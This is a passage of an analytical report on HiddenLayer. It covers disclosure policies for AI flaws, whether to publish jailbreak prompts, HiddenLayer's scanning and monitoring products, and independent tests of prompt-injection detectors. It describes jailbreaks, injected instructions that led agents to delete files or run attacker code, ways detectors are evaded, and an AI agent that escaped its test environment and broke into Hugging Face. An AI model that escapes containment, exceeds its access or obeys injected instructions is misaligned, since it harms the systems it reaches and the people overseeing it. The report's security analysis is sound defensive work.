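A researcher who wants to warn a developer may find no one responsible for receiving the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

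Piao and colleagues then counted how often these policies accepted or excluded particular problems.

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the contrast between prompt injection and jailbreaking makes sense. An injection can make a model act against its user's interests or expose another person's data, which resembles a conventional security breach. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session", and added that complete mitigation might be infeasible. For AI flaws in general, other companies objected that the behaviour was expected, that researchers could not reproduce it consistently or that it had no demonstrable security impact.

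Google's argument is stronger for a rude chatbot than for weapons instructions, whose victims would be people outside the conversation. By the same reasoning, HiddenLayer could perhaps have reported its override of the healthcare chatbot's system prompt as prompt injection. Most of the policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it.

The figure of 36% exaggerates the difficulty HiddenLayer would have faced. Most of the companies without a channel did not develop large models, and only 8% of model providers lacked one. Piao and colleagues also found that some companies that paid no bounty for AI problems still accepted reports through a separate channel. Anthropic sought reports about the safety of its models, and one bounty programme focused on universal jailbreaks. The study ran until August 2025, so some of these policies may have been different in April, but the largest developers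 could generally be reached.

### Whether to publish the prompts

The usual argument for a disclosure deadline is that secrecy protects users until a patch arrives. If no complete patch is coming, a researcher could use the same argument to justify either publishing at once, because waiting achieves little, or withholding the prompt indefinitely, because users will never be fully protected.

Publication lets defenders test their own systems and lets other researchers check the finding. Chen and colleagues could test the Policy Puppetry template on newer models only because HiddenLayer had released it. By the time of the webinar, other developers had also written tools that they said could detect the attack. A public demonstration also puts pressure on vendors, particularly those whose policies exclude jailbreaks. Cylance released a patch three days after Skylight Cyber published its bypass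 without warning, although one vendor updating a filter could act much faster than eight model developers.

Publication also means that attackers don't have to invent the prompt. McCauley and colleagues described Policy Puppetry as a "point-and-shoot approach" that requires no complex knowledge. If they were right, releasing the template gave unskilled people a capability they had lacked. If the template was less reliable than they claimed, or the answers it produced less useful, publication did less harm and the finding was less alarming.

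There is little evidence about actual misuse. When a webinar attendee asked whether attackers were using the technique, Malcolm Harkins, HiddenLayer's chief security and trust officer, said that they probably were but that companies lacked the tools to detect it. He cited no known case. The absence of reports is weak reassurance, because misuse in a private chatbot conversation may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

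MLCommons made the opposite choice for its 2026 jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues withheld the prompts, templates, code and identities of the attacks. They published the broad categories of attack, the scoring rules, the measured error rates of their automated judge and an overall result for each model. They keep the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations.

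Because nobody can take back published material, Maple and colleagues judged each release by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They asked how severe and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers' main obstacle was a lack of information or of physical materials. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. They also withheld each model's scores on individual types of harm because they could not yet give reliable margins of error. Before release, they sent the preliminary results and the disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts.

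The drawbacks of this caution are that outsiders cannot rerun the benchmark and that a review by a member organisation is less independent than one by a critic with no connection to MLCommons. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that open release helps reproducibility and that the makers of JailbreakBench, another public test, require it. But Maple and colleagues argue that public prompts invite the tuning that MLCommons wants to prevent.

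The comparison with HiddenLayer is imperfect because MLCommons collected known techniques and had a test to protect, whereas HiddenLayer was announcing a new technique and had to show that it worked. But HiddenLayer could have shown this without publishing a template. It could have sent the prompts to the developers and a few independent testers, then published a general description with success rates and the testers' findings.

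## What HiddenLayer sells and how its findings were received

HiddenLayer sells a platform that scans model files before anyone uses them, attacks finished systems to find weaknesses, and monitors AI applications while they run. In an older product sheet, HiddenLayer called these three main functions Model Scanner, Automated Red Teaming, and AI Detection & Response. It has since renamed them and added a module that lists the models and agents an organisation is running.

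### Scanning and attack testing

The scanner looks through model files for hidden code and other dangers of the kind HiddenLayer's early research described. Microsoft uses it to check open and third-party models before adding them to the catalogue on Azure, its cloud service. Hiep Dang, a HiddenLayer vice president, co-wrote Microsoft's announcement, which lists checks for malicious code, software vulnerabilities, backdoors, and signs of tampering with the model's layers or weights. At launch the scans did not cover models that customers had fine-tuned or imported directly from Hugging Face.

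HiddenLayer also offers an inventory of each model's components and a record of its versions and origins, according to the company's *Secure Every Model You Build, Buy, or Borrow*. The record could expose a backdoor like ShadowLogic if an attacker altered the file after the customer first scanned it, but it would help much less if the first copy already contained the backdoor.

The attack tool sends hostile prompts to a customer's model, application or agent. HiddenLayer's *Simulate Attacks on Your AI* describes attempts to extract or override the system prompt and to push an agent into unauthorised actions. The customer receives a report with a suggested fix for each failure. A clean report means only that none of the tool's attempts succeeded.

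### Monitoring prompts, outputs and tool calls

The runtime product monitors a model's inputs and outputs. LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many models, can send every request and response to HiddenLayer, according to LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails*. The customer can then block unsafe content or remove parts of it. For agents, the product also monitors tool calls and what the tools return, according to HiddenLayer's *Detect and Stop AI Threats at Runtime*.

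According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated document that appears to be HiddenLayer's product documentation, the detector uses a classifier trained on public and private data to find prompts that resemble its training examples in meaning. It uses simpler pattern matching to find personal data, web addresses and computer code. HiddenLayer trains the classifier to recognise injections in seven languages and does not guarantee its performance in others.

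The classifier treats an instruction typed by a user the same as one hidden in a PDF. This is simple, but it ignores useful information about where the instruction came from. "Delete these files" may be a reasonable request from the computer's owner but an attack in a web page, so the words alone are not always enough to identify an attack.

HiddenLayer's Agent Harness Security, released in August 2026, takes more of the context into account. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, files, tools and the ability to run commands. Purewal (2026) writes in *Agent Harness Security* that the company built the product after its researchers found that attacks on coding agents kept exploiting the harness rather than the model.

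The product connects to a coding agent's hooks, the points where other software can inspect or change what the agent is doing. It records prompts, file reads and commands, and looks for dangerous combinations across a whole session. For example, an instruction hidden in source code might do nothing until the agent runs a command much later. The product can block the command, remove a password before the model sees it, or correct a poisoned tool response so the agent can keep working.

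HiddenLayer's *Secure the AI Harness Behind Autonomous Agents* gives Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot as examples of coding agents. Their hooks differ, so the product may be able to block an action in one agent but only record it in another. HiddenLayer promises to show customers which controls are active in each.

The company has also described what its platform cannot do. In *HiddenLayer Solutions for the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, Bruchanski (2026) matches the platform's modules to the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had reduced an agent's refusals to test its hacking ability, and the agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bruchanski writes that no single product would have prevented the whole incident. Customers would still have had to restrict over-privileged accounts and replace a database password that never expired.

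Bruchanski calls the agent's search through stored secrets "a textbook detection" for the runtime product. That may be right, but Bruchanski does not report replaying the agent's actions through the product to see whether it would raise an alarm.

### Funding and customers

HiddenLayer announced a $100 million funding round on 2 September 2026. Delta-v Capital led the round, and Ten Eleven Ventures, Morgan Stanley, Booz Allen Ventures and Microsoft's venture fund, M12, took part. Microsoft also uses HiddenLayer's scanner. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported that the company would invest in securing coding agents.

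In its announcement, HiddenLayer said its annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, but it did not give the revenue in dollars, so the growth may have started from a small base. It also said that it had signed more than 50 new platform customers, including banks, insurers, airlines and US defence and intelligence bodies, and that it helps an unnamed "leading frontier model provider" protect more than 700 million weekly users.

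HiddenLayer is also one of more than 20 industry partners in Prometheus, a US Department of Energy project that applies AI to nuclear power. The department selected the project for $60 million in funding over three years, subject to approval by Congress. HiddenLayer has not said how much of this it will receive.

Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures argued in the funding announcement that companies don't shift their budgets this fast unless a problem is urgent. Rapid sales suggest that buyers are worried, but they are weaker evidence that the product works, because customers may never notice the attacks the product misses. HiddenLayer's own 2026 survey found that nearly a third of organisations did not know for certain whether they had suffered an AI-related breach.

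### From a jailbreak to a sales pitch

McCauley and colleagues ended the Policy Puppetry announcement by arguing that models cannot police themselves and recommending HiddenLayer's platform. A successful jailbreak supports the claim about models, because it shows that training alone is not enough. The Hugging Face intrusion provides another reason for outside controls, since a developer may deliberately reduce a model's refusals.

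The extra safeguard need not be a detector. In their OpenClaw study, HiddenLayer's researchers mostly recommended approval before tools run and limits that the agent cannot lift. These measures can contain the damage even when nobody recognises the attack. They do less for a chatbot that has no tools and can cause harm only through text, so a detector is a more natural choice there.

A jailbreak's success against a model is not evidence that HiddenLayer's detector would catch it. A fair test would run the published prompts and many reworded versions through the detector, along with ordinary policy and configuration files. Developers give models such files every day, so a detector that blocked them all would stop Policy Puppetry but be useless to a software company.

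HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in alarming findings because they strengthen the case for its products. According to HiddenLayer's summary, Chris Sestito's podcast interview also covered why guardrails should not come from the company that builds the model. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a developer may be slow to admit its own model's faults, but it also supports HiddenLayer's sales pitch.

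This interest is a reason to give more weight to the findings that outsiders have checked, but it does not make the research wrong. R's developers confirmed the flaw that HiddenLayer reported to them, and anyone could try the Policy Puppetry prompts.

HiddenLayer has also published research that is awkward for companies that sell detectors. It reported in its TokenBreak work that attackers could get malicious text past some of the classifiers meant to catch it, and in its EchoGram work that they could make some guardrails give the wrong verdict. The founders had already learned at Cylance that attackers could fool detectors.

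HiddenLayer generally advises customers to layer their defences. Bruchanski used the phrase "Defense in depth, not a silver bullet" about the Hugging Face intrusion. A second layer helps less if it fails on the same inputs as the first. Suppose 10% of attacks work on a model and a detector misses 20% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 2% of attacks get past both. If the detector misses every attack that works on the model, 10% still get through.

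### What independent tests show about detectors

There appears to be no credible independent test of HiddenLayer's detectors. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* advises buyers to look for a high detection rate on malicious prompts and a low rate of false alarms on harmless ones. The company gives neither rate on its product pages for runtime monitoring and Agent Harness Security. On the Agent Harness Security page, it claims a "75%+" reduction in exposure to AI exploits but does not say how it measured this or what baseline it used.

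*10 AI Security Tools That Actually Catch Prompt Injection (Tested)*, an anonymous article on the website Daily AI Bites, reports that HiddenLayer's product blocked 37 of 47 attacks, which put it fourth out of ten. This result is not reliable. The article does not include the prompts used, and it wrongly treats two other companies' products as one. Its scoring also ignores false alarms, so a tool that blocked every message would have got full marks.

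Academic tests of rival products show why the missing numbers matter. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, identified 13 security tools but could test only seven, mainly because the makers of most of the proprietary ones did not take part. HiddenLayer's product was not among the 13. Palit and Woods ran 500 prompts, about three-quarters of them malicious, first alone and then with the application's system prompt attached. The results for five of the tools were:

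| Tool | Attacks caught, prompt alone | False alarms, prompt alone | Attacks caught, with system prompt | False alarms, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 41.6% | 4.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 7.4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 31.9% | 9.9% |

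Even the lower false alarm rates could be a burden in practice, because most real prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a tool with Lakera Guard's results in the first test would catch about 50 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts and raise about 5,700 false alarms. The tested products have probably changed since the study, but a buyer would need both the detection rate and the false alarm rate to judge HiddenLayer's.

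Documents full of formal rules are particularly difficult for detectors. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports a test of eleven detectors on legal contracts containing injected instructions, and concludes that none was usable for the task. Some flagged nearly every contract and others almost none. A contract's score after injection depended heavily on its score before, so the detectors were largely reacting to the contract's ordinary language. The detector that best ranked altered contracts above the originals could detect that the text had been edited, but not that the edit was hostile.

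The detectors that the paper singles out come from other makers, including Meta and ProtectAI. The difficulty is still relevant to Policy Puppetry, which also hides an attack in text that looks like legitimate rules. HiddenLayer's classifier may perform better, but this would need testing.

The scanner has a similar gap. *DITTO* (2026) compares a new scanner for Pickle files with three existing ones, none of them HiddenLayer's, using 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. Microsoft's use of HiddenLayer's scanner suggests that a large, technically capable customer found it valuable, but the announcement gives no detection rate.

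Market reviews add little information about HiddenLayer. *Generative AI Defense* (Care, 2025), a report for the analyst firm KuppingerCole, evaluated nine products and placed HiddenLayer among 15 other "vendors to watch". It found that most products could detect basic prompt injection but that indirect injection and multi-step attacks remained largely unaddressed. Eight months later, HiddenLayer released Agent Harness Security, which aims to address both. HiddenLayer has an average rating of 4.5 on Gartner's review site, from only six reviews.

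### Press coverage and public debate

Journalists spread the Policy Puppetry claim without doing much to check it. Tony Bradley's article, which appeared in Forbes and on TechSpective, relied on HiddenLayer's researchers. SecurityWeek reported the company's results, and Futurism presented the finding to a general audience. None of them published its own success rate, so their coverage does not independently confirm the claim.

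Bradley's headline also claimed more than the announcement did. It said one prompt could bypass every major model's safeguards, but McCauley and colleagues had said this only of their adaptable template.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, some commenters objected that people could find the same dangerous information elsewhere. This is a fair challenge to HiddenLayer's warnings about anthrax and uranium, because the company did not show that the models' answers were more useful than a web search. The objection is less convincing as a general rule, because even when the information is public, a model can explain a difficult source, correct a user's mistakes and answer follow-up questions.

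Others regarded refusal as censorship and were glad to see it fail. Their objection is to the purpose of safety training and has no bearing on whether HiddenLayer's technical claim is true. A business, such as a clinic with a booking assistant, might also want to limit its chatbot for reasons that have little to do with censorship.

The main reply was that a model that can be manipulated into saying something can also be manipulated into taking actions. HiddenLayer's agent research supports this concern, since hidden text led Claude to delete a file system and OpenClaw to run an attacker's code. But those attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, so the user was the victim. The reply is strongest when an agent reads material from strangers or can do things its user should not be able to do, as when a customer talks to a company's support agent.

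Academic researchers have treated Policy Puppetry as a technique worth testing. Chen and colleagues, for example, used its template as a baseline for their own attacks, which shows that it had become a recognised reference point within months. Using it as a baseline is not an endorsement of HiddenLayer's claim, because researchers often choose baselines that they expect to beat.

Most of the praise from named people concerns HiddenLayer and its products rather than Policy Puppetry. HiddenLayer quotes Tomas Maldonado, the National Football League's security chief, and Josh Lemos, security chief at the software company GitLab. Both say that AI needs dedicated protection and that HiddenLayer provides it. The company chose these quotations, and neither man gives a test result. The clearest criticism from a named source came from the R Core Team, which accepted HiddenLayer's bug report but thought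 the company had exaggerated its importance.

In one of the endorsements, Doug Merritt, a former chief executive of the software company Splunk, praises HiddenLayer's detection product for working "without ever needing to access a customer's sensitive data". This may have been true of an earlier version, but according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, HiddenLayer's hosted service stores the prompts it analyses, which can contain sensitive data, and uses them to improve its system. Customers who run the software themselves can turn this collection off in connected mode, and in disconnected mode the software sends nothing back to HiddenLayer.
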